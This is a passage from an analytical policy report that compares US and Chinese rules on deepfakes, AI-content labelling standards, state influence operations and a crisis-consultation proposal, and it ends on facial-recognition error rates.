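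The two countries also treat anonymity differently. Chinese providers must link every publishing user to a real identity, which helps police trace satirists as well as fraudsters. The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets people post anonymously but requires victims to give a signature and contact details when they request removal.

American negotiators could fairly easily support a shared list of fraud techniques or nudify tools, but they would have trouble with a joint commitment against "false information", because Chinese officials could cite it when punishing speech that American courts would protect.

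### Objections in China

Some of the criticism within China concerns cost. CTILS objects that the digital human draft would impose similar duties on firms of every size, although only large platforms already have the reviewers and software it requires. It suggests lighter duties for smaller platforms and for companies that only supply the underlying technology. It also asks how the draft's emergency powers would fit with the Civil Code, under which platforms both act on complaints and forward them to the accused user.

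Supporters reply that responsibility has to be shared more widely because more people use the technology. Yu Xun, a law professor in Shanghai, notes that ordinary users can now create and publish digital humans, so rules aimed at a few big companies would miss many of the people responsible. This is a good reason to cover small operators, but it doesn't show that they need the same review systems as the largest platforms. CTILS's proposal for graded duties is therefore still reasonable.

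Providers in China can verify users through a national internet identity service run by the police ministry. In *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), the human-rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warned that the service would further restrict expression and hinder the work of human rights defenders. The government adopted it anyway, and the final measures took effect in July 2025.

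Officials defend the service as a way to protect personal information. It gives each person a code that contains no readable identity details, so an app can confirm that a user is real without collecting their name or card number. This benefits users because thieves can't steal those details from the app. But the state, which the rights groups feared most, can still connect the code to the person.

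### Objections in the United States

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act worry that platforms will remove too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the 48-hour deadline leaves little time to check a complaint and that the Act gives the person who posted an image no formal way to contest its removal. Platforms have an incentive to remove even lawful pictures, because a penalty for keeping an unlawful one would be worse than annoying a user. President Trump added to the concern when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

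Defenders can answer that the Act covers a narrow class of images and requires the complainant to act in good faith. Speed also matters more here than in most content disputes, because removing an image helps the victim little after thousands of people have copied it. A few months of enforcement cannot show how often people abuse the process.

Mike Masnick condemns nudification apps and thinks people should shun those who use them, but he considers Minnesota's ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. xAI has sued to block it. Unlike the federal Act, a ban on the tool can prevent the image from being made. But general image software that can undress a photo also has many lawful uses, so a law has to distinguish what a tool is for from what it can do. Tennessee tried to do this by limiting its law to tools whose main purpose is unauthorised copying. That test would catch a dedicated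 nudify app but probably not Grok.

The NO FAKES Act faces a similar objection. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that a few senators raised First Amendment concerns in committee, though they thought they could resolve them before a full vote. Tech Times reads the bill as requiring platforms to monitor for replicas as well as answer complaints, which would bring it closer to the Chinese duty to review content. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, argues in Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) that students and other ordinary people need protection from cloning as much as artists do. Her argument is strong support for a right against cloning but weaker support for constant monitoring, because a court can enforce that right without platforms scanning everyone's posts.

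## Could a label on synthetic media work in both countries?

Laws against fraud and sexual deepfakes mostly punish people after they have done harm. A label can help earlier, because viewers and platforms may recognise a fake before anyone acts on it. China has required labels on synthetic media since September 2025, and California since August 2026. But the two governments chose different formats, so one country's platforms may not read the other's labels.

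### China's visible and hidden labels

China's labelling measures set out the duties of each party, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format of the labels. According to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, it is the country's first mandatory standard on AI.

People can see or hear the explicit label. On a video, it must appear at the edge or corner of the opening frame for at least two seconds, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. It must combine a term for AI with a word for generation or synthesis, in characters at least 5% as tall as the frame's shortest side (54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide). An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

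The implicit label is a line of text in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture or sound. It appears under the heading "AIGC", for AI-generated content, and has seven fields.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if AI made the content, 2 if it may have, 3 if the platform suspects it |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company whose tool made the file |
| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the file |
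| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from that company |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributed the file |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the file |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform |

AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) requires a platform to check for this label when a user publishes a file. If the platform finds the label, it must add a notice that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform must add a notice that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither this label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must add a notice that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. In all three cases, the platform must also add its own code and number to the metadata.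 A fake with no label, declaration or detectable trace gets no notice.

An AI service may provide a file without the visible label at a user's request if its terms make the user responsible for labelling, but it must keep logs for at least six months. The measures also extend the earlier ban on removing or hiding labels to cover forging them and supplying tools to remove, hide or forge them.

Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) translates an article in which Yu Yonghe, head of a CAC technology bureau, explains these choices. Yu considers watermarks more robust than metadata but too complex for many small platforms. To keep costs down, the rules also require a record of only the latest platform and do not require platforms to detect unlabelled AI content.

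According to Yu, four months after the rules began, large AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items, and large platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. These totals show that companies built the labelling system, but not how much synthetic media went unlabelled. They also include text, so many of the 150 billion items may be chatbot answers that nobody posted. In a survey by TC260's secretariat, 60% of respondents thought the labels helped them identify AI content, but the survey did not test whether people had become better at spotting fakes.

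### A signed record of the file's history

C2PA's record, called a Content Credential, is harder to forge. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes the four steps an AI tool would take to create the record for a video it has just made.

1. The tool lists statements about the file, such as which software made it. C2PA calls these statements assertions.
2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the whole file or a chosen part of it. Changing one pixel in that part gives a different hash. The tool adds the hash to the list, which ties the list to this particular video.
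3. It gathers the list into a "claim" and signs it with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate that identifies the owner of the key. Software that later checks the video looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers, which C2PA manages.

In simplified form, the signature is

s = Sign(private key, H(claim))

where H is the hash function. Anyone can check *s* with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. A successful check means that the signer attached these statements to this file and that nobody has since changed the statements or the protected part of the file. It does not mean that the statements are true.

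When someone edits the video in compatible software, the software adds a new record and keeps the old one. The system is voluntary. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that records can have gaps, because other software may change a file without updating them. C2PA says version 2.3, released in February 2026, extended the records to live video and plain text documents.

The Chinese standard does not require a signature. A company can put one in the reserved field, but the example in Geopolitechs' translation is only 40 characters long, about the length of a simple hash. If a company stored only a hash, a forger could change the label and calculate a new one.

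### Watermarks

A watermark puts the mark in the picture or sound itself. One simple method adds a secret pattern to an image. Let *xᵢ* be the brightness of pixel *i*, and let *wᵢ* be either +1 or −1, in a random order that only the tool's maker knows. The tool publishes

yᵢ = xᵢ + αwᵢ

where α is small. To look for the pattern, the detector subtracts the image's average brightness ȳ and computes

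c = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)

In an unmarked image the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, so *c* is close to zero, while in a marked image it is close to α. If an image has a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 steps on a scale of 256, chance alone moves *c* by about 0.05. The detector can therefore easily detect a change of one step per pixel, which no viewer would notice.

This simple version fails if someone crops or resizes the image, because the pattern no longer lines up. Commercial systems such as Google's SynthID use neural networks to make marks that survive more editing. A watermark remains when a platform deletes metadata, but only someone with the right detector can read it. Companies hesitate to publish their detectors, since an attacker could use one to test ways of removing the mark.

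The C2PA standard allows a watermark to hold a reference to a signed record in a database, so a platform can recover the record even if someone has stripped it from the file. China's standard permits watermarks but does not require them.

### What American law requires

Federal policy offers little on labels, so the main American rules are Californian. The California AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and SB 1000 amended it on 30 September. The Act originally covered AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but the amended text published by CalMatters (2026) covers any publicly accessible system that generates images, video or audio in California, with a few exceptions. A Chinese company that offers a video generator there must comply.

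The company's tool must add a hidden mark, as far as technically feasible. The mark must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must follow or work with widely recognised industry standards, and be permanent or extremely difficult to remove. China's implicit label would probably not meet these requirements, because it has no field for the time or version and anyone can delete it with ordinary software. The company must also offer a free tool for checking its marks. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

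California dropped the option of a visible label, which China requires. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the amendment, argued that visible labels lead people to assume anything unlabelled is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). This is a reasonable criticism of China's system too, since platforms there do not have to look for unlabelled fakes. But a hidden mark helps viewers only once a platform shows it to them.

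AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) will require large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an "established standards-setting body", and to let users inspect it. Platforms may not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones will have to offer similar marks on genuine recordings, whereas China's labels identify only synthetic media.

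### One video in each direction

Suppose a student in Chengdu uses a tool available only in mainland China to make a 30-second video of a flooded city. The student sends it to a cousin in Seattle, who posts it on an American platform.

The visible label probably survives if the cousin posts the whole video. But it only has to appear for the first two seconds, so trimming the opening can remove it. Americans may understand the label if the company wrote "AI" in Latin letters, but the standard also allows a notice written entirely in Chinese characters.

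The hidden label is more likely to disappear, because platforms often recompress videos and discard metadata. If it survives, American software could read it easily, because the field names are in English and TC260 has published guides to where the label goes in each type of file. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025) lists JPEG, PNG and HEIF among the image formats covered. A platform might still need a directory to match the producer's code to a company name.

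It is unclear whether California law will require platforms to look for the Chinese label in 2027. The law does not name C2PA or limit itself to American standards. A lawyer could argue that GB 45438 qualifies, since a national standards body issued it and companies have applied it to billions of items. A platform could answer that the Chinese label contains no editing history, and that the platform must display only data that "reliably" shows AI use, which an unsigned field does not. No court has ruled on this because the duty has not begun.

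Now suppose the cousin makes a video with an American tool and the student posts it on a Chinese platform. The file has a signed C2PA record and perhaps a watermark, but no visible label. The Chinese platform checks the file and finds no AIGC field. If the student declares that AI made the video, viewers learn that it may be synthetic. If the student says nothing, the platform could treat the C2PA record as a trace of AI and add a "suspected" notice, but only if its software reads such records. Chinese viewers would see a weaker warning or none, even if the C2PA record explicitly identifies the video as made with an AI tool.

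The platform would then write its own data into the file, which can invalidate the American signature. Under C2PA's specification, some signers can leave ordinary metadata out of the hash to avoid this, but compressing the video would still change the part that the hash protects. The Chinese ban on removing labels covers only the labels described in the measures.

| Mark | Chinese video on an American platform | American video on a Chinese platform |
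|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Kept unless trimmed or cropped; viewers may not understand it | Usually absent at the start; the platform may add one |
| Hidden AIGC label | Often lost; readable if kept, but no clear duty to read it | Absent at the start; added if the user declares AI or the platform suspects it |
| Signed C2PA record | Usually absent | Often lost or invalid after compression; no duty to read it |
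| Watermark | May survive; unreadable without the Chinese company's detector | May survive; unreadable without the American company's detector |

A company that offers a tool in both China and California would have to mark the tool's output twice, once under each set of rules. This would solve much of the problem for honest users, at some cost to the company. A company that also sold to Europe would have another reason to follow California's rules. The leaders of the group that drafted the European Union's marking rules describe those rules as aligned with California's, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

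### How labels fail

Even within one country, many labels never reach the viewer. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight large platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and users had to open the description to see it. That month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that it had posted 516 AI-generated items on five platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30%. Indicator's larger test is better evidence of a general problem, but both tests preceded California's platform duties, which should give the companies a stronger reason to show labels. China needs a similar independent test, since Yu's figures count the labels that companies added but not the items they failed to label.

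Some marks are lost by accident because they do not withstand compression, added noise or conversion to another file type, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Someone who wants to get rid of the original file's metadata can film the screen, since the new recording will not contain it.

Forging a label may do more damage than removing one. Anyone with a metadata editor could write "Label: 1" into a genuine video of police beating a protester. A Chinese platform that followed the rules would then tell viewers that AI had made the video. The measures forbid forging labels, but the field is unsigned, so the platform cannot tell who wrote it.

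C2PA signatures make such forgery harder, though not impossible. In September 2025 Nikon revoked certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make the camera sign an image it had not taken. The signed system still had an advantage, because Nikon could withdraw its endorsement once it knew of the fault.

Open-weight models create a different gap. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so people can run the model on their own computers and delete the code that adds a mark. Alibaba has released several of its Wan video models this way. China's measures require online services to mark files, so someone using such a model at home would mainly have to declare the result as synthetic when posting it.

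From January 2027 California will bar websites from knowingly offering downloads of models that add no marks. A company that learns that a known licensee has altered its system to break the rules must also end the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). But the company need not monitor its licensees, and neither rule helps with copies that people have already downloaded. Criminals and governments running influence operations would probably use copies that add no marks, so a common label would help more with ordinary users' videos than with deliberate deception.

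A correct label can still leave a viewer misinformed. For *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) interviewed 23 people who work on synthetic media in companies, news organisations, campaign groups and governments, and found limits to what AI labels can do for audiences. Leibowicz also points out that people can deceive with simple edits, without AI. An old video of a real riot with a false date would need no label in either country. The policymakers interviewed came only from North America and Europe, so the study offers little evidence about how Chinese officials see these limits.

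### Whose signatures to trust

Requiring signatures on Chinese labels would solve one problem but raise a political one, because someone has to decide which companies' signatures count. C2PA now controls its own list of accepted signers, and Chinese officials may not want an industry group founded by Western companies to decide whether a Chinese firm is trustworthy. American platforms may be equally reluctant to accept signers that the CAC has approved.

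Browser makers have faced a similar dispute over the certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2015 a company authorised by CNNIC, China's official internet registry, issued unauthorised certificates for Google's sites. Google and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from CNNIC, which called Google's decision unacceptable. The decisions protected users but showed how much power the owners of a trust list have over foreign organisations.

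The two countries could publish separate lists of trusted signers. An American platform could then show that a Chinese company had signed a video and that a Chinese body had vouched for the company's identity, without endorsing either. Viewers need to know who signed a file more than they need to know whether the other government approves of the signer. Each country would still need a way to report stolen keys quickly, because a criminal with a trusted company's key could sign anything in that company's name.

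### Two proposals for connecting the systems

In *Beyond Accusation*, Dong (2026) expects compatible provenance standards to let each side trace the other's videos to their source and see whether anyone has altered them.

Tracing the source of synthetic media is feasible, because American and Chinese engineers could build readers for each other's label formats from published documents, and TC260 could share its directory of company codes. To show whether someone altered a video, Chinese companies would also have to sign their labels. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reports that TC260 has issued guidance on protecting metadata, which could be a starting point.

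Siddiqui and colleagues recommend working through industry, with C2PA either including Chinese companies in its existing discussions or setting up a separate track for them. Part of this has since happened. TikTok now sits on C2PA's steering committee and is the most prominent participant with a Chinese parent, ByteDance. However, ByteDance has held only a minority share in TikTok's American business since January 2026.

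ByteDance also owns Doubao and Douyin, which Yu names among the services applying China's labels. ByteDance therefore has experience with both systems and could test how to convert between them. But TikTok does not operate in mainland China, and its presence on the committee does not commit Chinese regulators or companies such as Alibaba to anything.

A separate track would give TC260 a more direct role, and Chinese companies could take part without first accepting C2PA's trust list. The risk is that it could produce another standard instead of connecting the existing ones. Including more Chinese firms in C2PA would avoid that, but the Chinese government would have less control over the result. The separate track looks sufficient for reading labels, which requires little trust. Agreeing on which signers to trust would probably require officials as well.

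International standards bodies could provide a more neutral setting. Both countries' national standards bodies belong to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has been developing ISO 22144, a standard for Content Credentials based on C2PA's work. In 2025 ISO and its partner for electrical standards published the first part of JPEG Trust, a framework for image provenance that builds on C2PA. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, works with both bodies in a group on AI and multimedia authenticity. In July 2025 the group published a survey of existing standards and a paper on policy options.

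An ISO standard would make it easier for Beijing to accept C2PA's format without appearing to adopt an American one. GB 45438, China's own mandatory standard, would still apply unless China chose to change it. Yu's article leaves some room for cooperation. It calls for more international exchange on labelling and for technical work on mutual recognition of hidden labels, although between platforms and not explicitly between countries. But it also presents the Chinese system as a model for others, so Chinese officials may prefer foreign platforms to adopt their format.

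### What a label reveals about its user

Privacy advocates can object that a hidden label might expose the person who made a file. China's implicit label has no field for a user's name, but companies can use its two unique numbers to identify the user. The AI company can link its number to the account that generated the file, and Chinese law requires the company to know who owns that account. The platform can link the other number to the person who posted it. Police investigating a satirical video could ask one company who made it and another who shared it.

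The same numbers help investigators find fraudsters. Yu says labelling can help with forged evidence in court and dishonest refund claims by shoppers.

A C2PA record usually identifies the tool or its maker, and it can include details of the camera and a small copy of the image. If someone later blurs a face, a copy from before the edit could still show the face unless the software removes that copy. C2PA strongly encourages companies to let users control what the record includes, but does not require it. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* describes a separate addition that can link a named person or organisation to the record. A news agency may want this link, but someone filming soldiers may be safer without it.

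California sets firmer limits on the use of personal information. Under the amended Act, a checking tool may not reveal personal information unless the person concerned expressly consents. The company must warn that person that nobody can remove the information from copies already in circulation. It may keep personal information from the files people check only as far as the law strictly requires. But the Act still requires a unique identifier, and a company that stores this with its customer records could trace the user.

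China and California both require labels to show that AI was involved, which company's tool was used, and a unique number. A common minimum could include these and a signature. It could leave out names, locations, camera serial numbers and the Chinese platform's posting number, because a foreign viewer can learn that a video is synthetic without them.

The unique number is the hardest part to make safe. Strangers would learn nothing from a random number, and companies could delete the link to the user's account after a short time. But China requires services to keep logs for at least six months when they supply files without a visible label. A common format could limit what foreign platforms learn about a Chinese user, but it would not protect that user from a request to the company in China.

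## Can the two cooperate on deepfakes while accusing each other of propaganda?

Labels only work if people are willing to use them, and governments running covert influence operations have no wish to do so. Investigators have traced such operations to both China and the United States. Most of these operations either didn't use AI or used it for text, cartoons or profile pictures rather than convincing deepfakes. Few found much of an audience without paying for it.

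### Operations linked to China

The most detailed recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had apparently gone ahead with other tools.

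The status report included a rare hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found matching memes on several sites, posted by accounts created around the end of October. This match between private notes and public posts is strong evidence that the campaign existed.

The user's wider claims are harder to check. The user described 300 operators in one province, forged documents from a US county court, and agents who posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (about 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. On one YouTube channel that attacked Takaichi, no video had more than four views. Harassment may have worked better than persuasion, since the user also described dissidents who posted less or gave up.

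In the Philippines, payments link fake accounts to the Chinese state. Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (2025) describes fake Filipino profiles run by InfinitUs, a Manila marketing firm that worked for the Chinese embassy. Reporters reviewed a 2023 contract for "guiding public opinion" and the firm's progress reports, interviewed two former employees, and identified at least ten fake Facebook accounts. The firm also created a news outlet with about 300,000 TikTok followers, but a former employee said it had bought fake likes and follows, so the figure overstates the outlet's real audience.

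Chinese-linked accounts were also active before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The research firm Graphika found accounts that posed as American voters and questioned the integrity of the elections (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). It linked them to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese network, by their tactics and the history of some accounts. Darren Linvill, who studies the network at Clemson University, saw "no chance" that the network would tip a real political conversation.

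OpenAI found two more campaigns, which attacked American data centres and tariffs. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives both the lowest rating on a six-point scale of reach. One network also spread false claims about OpenAI, which gave the company a commercial interest in publicising the campaigns. Its finding that they had little reach runs against that interest.

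Taiwan is a more dangerous setting, because a convincing fake there could mislead two armed forces. *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a Chinese network that Meta removed from Facebook. Its operators hid behind Taiwanese internet addresses and spent about $15,000 on advertising. They seem to have worked manually, but researchers found part of an AI prompt in a post on a separate Chinese content farm. The prompt was for an article of up to 500 words for Taiwanese readers.

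Other evidence is about propaganda China may be preparing. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had built profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). GoLaxy called the claims misinformation, Thomson reported in The Register. The profiles could help someone tailor propaganda to a politician, but they don't show that anyone has done so.

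### Operations linked to the United States

*Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) connects seven news sites to the Pentagon. Four of them share a Google tracking tag with an older site that named US Central Command as its sponsor. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor for the military's original network of such sites, was buying Google ads for all seven. DiResta cautions that these links do not prove who controlled the content or gave the orders.

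One of the seven, Entorno Diario, published for Latin American readers from 2023 to 2025. About 70% of the 553 articles DiResta recovered mentioned China or Chinese organisations, and none appeared to portray China's engagement in the region favourably. The site's posts received more than 56 million views on X. Its English account posted similar material but got only 2,426 views across 135 posts, which suggests that someone paid to promote the Spanish posts.

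Most of the content was true. DiResta checked 42 promoted articles and found one major factual error. The propaganda was in the selection and framing. For example, one article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital. Neither a deepfake detector nor a provenance label would have flagged that story.

A newer site, La Tilde, relies more heavily on AI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (2026) describes how it mixes personal finance tips with praise for US military operations. Some of its image file names still contained parts of the AI prompts. A defence official told The Intercept that the site operates on behalf of Special Operations Command South. The site was unfinished, and The Intercept gave no audience figures.

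An older American operation may have had graver consequences. In 2020 and 2021 the US military used fake Filipino accounts to spread distrust of Sinovac, the Chinese COVID-19 vaccine, according to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials. X used internet addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 accounts from a related campaign, aimed at Muslims, to Central Command and its contractors in Florida. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died after refusing a vaccine because of them.

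Over the next five to seven years, US Special Operations Command would also like to buy deepfake tools and AI agents that could "suppress dissenting arguments", according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025). This is evidence of the command's intent, but it doesn't show that the command has used such tools.

### What each government answers

Chinese officials deny the accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Associated Press that China "has never and will never interfere" in US elections. The foreign ministry gave Reuters a similar denial about the Philippines, and has long accused Washington of manipulating social media.

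US military commands have given different answers about La Tilde. Special Operations Command South replied to questions by sending the text of the site's About page, which discloses US government funding but does not name the military. Southern Command, which oversees US forces in the region, denied any connection. Special Operations Command says that people supervise its AI tools and that its operations do not target the American public, though the second assurance does not cover foreign audiences.

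The United States has closed offices that tracked foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 after Congress let its mandate expire. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025, accusing it of censorship and waste, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the original center an "assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program*. Democrats argued that the closure gave ground to Russia and China. The Justice Department had already disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.

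Washington still counters foreign propaganda. In March 2026 Rubio told diplomats to expose foreign falsehoods and coordinate with military psychological operations units (Satter, 2026, *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'*). But the closures probably left the US with fewer civilian specialists who could examine a suspicious video, and it would need such specialists in order to consult Beijing about one.

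### Dong's case for stability before truth

Dong Ting finds that disinformation comes up in US-China talks almost only as an accusation. Dong argues that when trust is low, officials assume the worst about anything unclear, and within hours they may treat an unverified video as an operation by the other government. Dong therefore wants the two governments to aim first for stability, which does not require them to agree on what is true.

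Dong's pause would delay any political response to a major incident involving AI-generated content by a few hours. In the earlier example of a fake video of an American admiral ordering a blockade, Beijing would ask Washington about the clip and hold back its public protest. Washington could check where the admiral had been and whether anyone had given such an order.

Forensic experts could rarely tell within a few hours whether a clip is fake, but a government can check its own orders and ask its own officials much faster. The procedure therefore suits fakes of officials and military forces better than, for example, a clip of a riot in a third country.

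Dong compares the idea to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Americans took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which they first used formally during the Six-Day War of 1967. Dong credits the link with giving leaders time to avoid irreversible decisions, although it settled none of the underlying disputes.

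The comparison is imperfect, because the hotline was meant to speed up communication, while Dong wants to slow down reactions. Washington and Moscow also used the hotline partly to explain what their own forces were doing. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards a US ship that Israel had attacked, so that Soviet leaders would not misread the flight. Johnson benefited from disclosing what his forces were doing, but a government running a covert operation benefits from hiding it.

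### If one of the governments made the fake

The American record suggests that a government would not confess in time. US officials privately admitted to the Philippines in June 2024 that the US had run the vaccine campaign, almost three years after it ended and only after Reuters had exposed it. They conceded "some missteps", according to Reuters' *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). In public, a Pentagon spokesman still said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters had quoted. Beijing has not conceded even that much about the operations described above.

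Dong's procedure could still help without a confession, because senior leaders may not know what their own side is doing. Contractors ran much of the American work, and the Chinese user described teams at the provincial level. A private warning could reach someone with the authority to stop them.

The vaccine campaign offers some support for this. Facebook warned the military about the campaign's fake accounts in the summer of 2020, but the military continued the campaign. The company complained to the new White House in early 2021, and by spring the National Security Council had ordered the military to stop, though some posts continued afterwards. A call to the right office can end an operation that the government still denies in public, but probably not within a few hours.

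### Using the delay as cover

A government could also exploit the pause. It might post a fake, ask for consultation and let the clip spread while the other side stays silent. It could also dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated. If a sailor filmed a coastguard ship ramming a fishing boat, the government at fault could call the video fake, demand the agreed few hours and use them to prepare its story. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when public awareness of deepfakes makes real evidence easier to deny.

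Firm limits would make such abuse less rewarding. The pause could end automatically after a set number of hours and cover only formal protests, sanctions and retaliation. Each side could still rescue people, protect its forces and announce that it was examining a video. Dong does not spell out these limits, but they fit a proposal that delays only political responses. With them, an abuser would gain only a few hours without an official protest, a delay worth accepting if the pause occasionally prevents a serious mistake.

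Domestic politics may be a bigger obstacle. Dong concedes that a leader can hardly tell an angry public to wait. An agreed procedure might give the leader a reason to ask for time, but an American president who relied on it could be accused of taking Beijing's word. The procedure would be easier to use when officials spot a fake before it becomes a scandal.

### When someone else made the fake

Dong's procedure works best when neither government made the fake, because both then have a reason to be honest. Others can produce fakes. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for one Russian network in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*.

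The AI model used to make a fake reveals little about who made it. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), US officials told reporters that operators in Iran and groups in Israel, as well as China, had used Chinese open-source models to run networks of fake accounts. The operators in OpenAI's two later cases were probably Chinese but used an American model. An investigator who traced a fake video to a Chinese model would still not know whether Beijing was involved.

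However, a government can't easily prove its innocence, and a guilty one can also blame a third party. The line between a state and a third party is also unclear, since private companies such as InfinitUs and General Dynamics have worked for governments. Beijing might also hesitate to expose a Russian network, and Washington one run by a friendly country.

The two sides can avoid much of this difficulty by asking whether the event in a clip happened before they ask who made the clip. If the admiral never ordered a blockade, there is no blockade, no matter who made the clip. Washington could show this without naming a culprit, and Beijing would not have to accept an American theory about who was responsible.

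### Which deepfakes both governments would gain from stopping

The shared interest is clearest for fraud and other criminal fakes. The chair of China's 2026 World AI Conference called in a statement for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. A commentator quoted by China Daily (2026) suggested including deepfakes among the malicious uses of AI that the two countries share information about.

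Even this cooperation would need limits. Chinese agents reportedly posed as US immigration officials, a trick many scammers also use. Chinese police might also treat a dissident's account as a hostile influence operation and ask American officials who owns it. To better protect dissidents, the two governments could exchange suspicious files and descriptions of methods, but not the identities of account holders.

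Both governments also have an interest in countering fakes that could start or worsen a crisis, because neither gains from reacting to an order that nobody gave. This is true even if one of them or its contractors made the fake, although that government would then be less honest when the two consulted.

The two governments' own influence operations mostly fall outside cooperation on deepfakes, though some Americans have wanted to include them. RAND's *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023) urged President Biden to seek a joint pledge with Xi based on China's own AI governance initiative, published a month earlier, which opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion. Such a pledge would expose hypocrisy if either government broke it, but each could still deny its operations. It would also not cover Entorno Diario's slanted but mostly accurate articles or fake accounts run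 by hand.

A promise not to make deepfakes of the other country's leaders or commanders would be narrower and clearer. The government whose official appeared in a clip could quickly recognise a fake, though it might struggle to prove who made it. Both governments could make this promise without withdrawing their accusations about other propaganda.

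## What do both countries want from limits on facial recognition?

Banks, phones and tax offices use face scans to check identity, and thieves use stolen photos and face-swapping software to pass as someone else. The US and Chinese governments both want to stop this fraud. But both also use facial recognition to find people, and neither has offered to give that up. Any limits they could agree on would be much narrower than the ones critics of surveillance want.

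### Why a search makes more mistakes than a check

Verification needs one comparison, while identification needs one for every face in the database, and each is another chance of error. Let *f* be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people, and *N* the number of faces in the database. A search for someone who is not there produces on average *N* × *f* false matches, and the chance of at least one is

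1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that *f* is one in a million.

| Faces compared | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (verification) | 0.000001 | One in a million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | About 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | More than 99.99% |

In a database of 10 million faces, almost every search for someone who isn't there returns at least one false match, and the average is ten. The operator could raise the threshold until the false match rate *f* was one in a billion. That would cut the average to one false match in 100 searches, but the software would miss more of the people it should find.

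The formula is only a guide. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points out that some search software does not work as a series of separate comparisons, so testers have to measure its errors directly.

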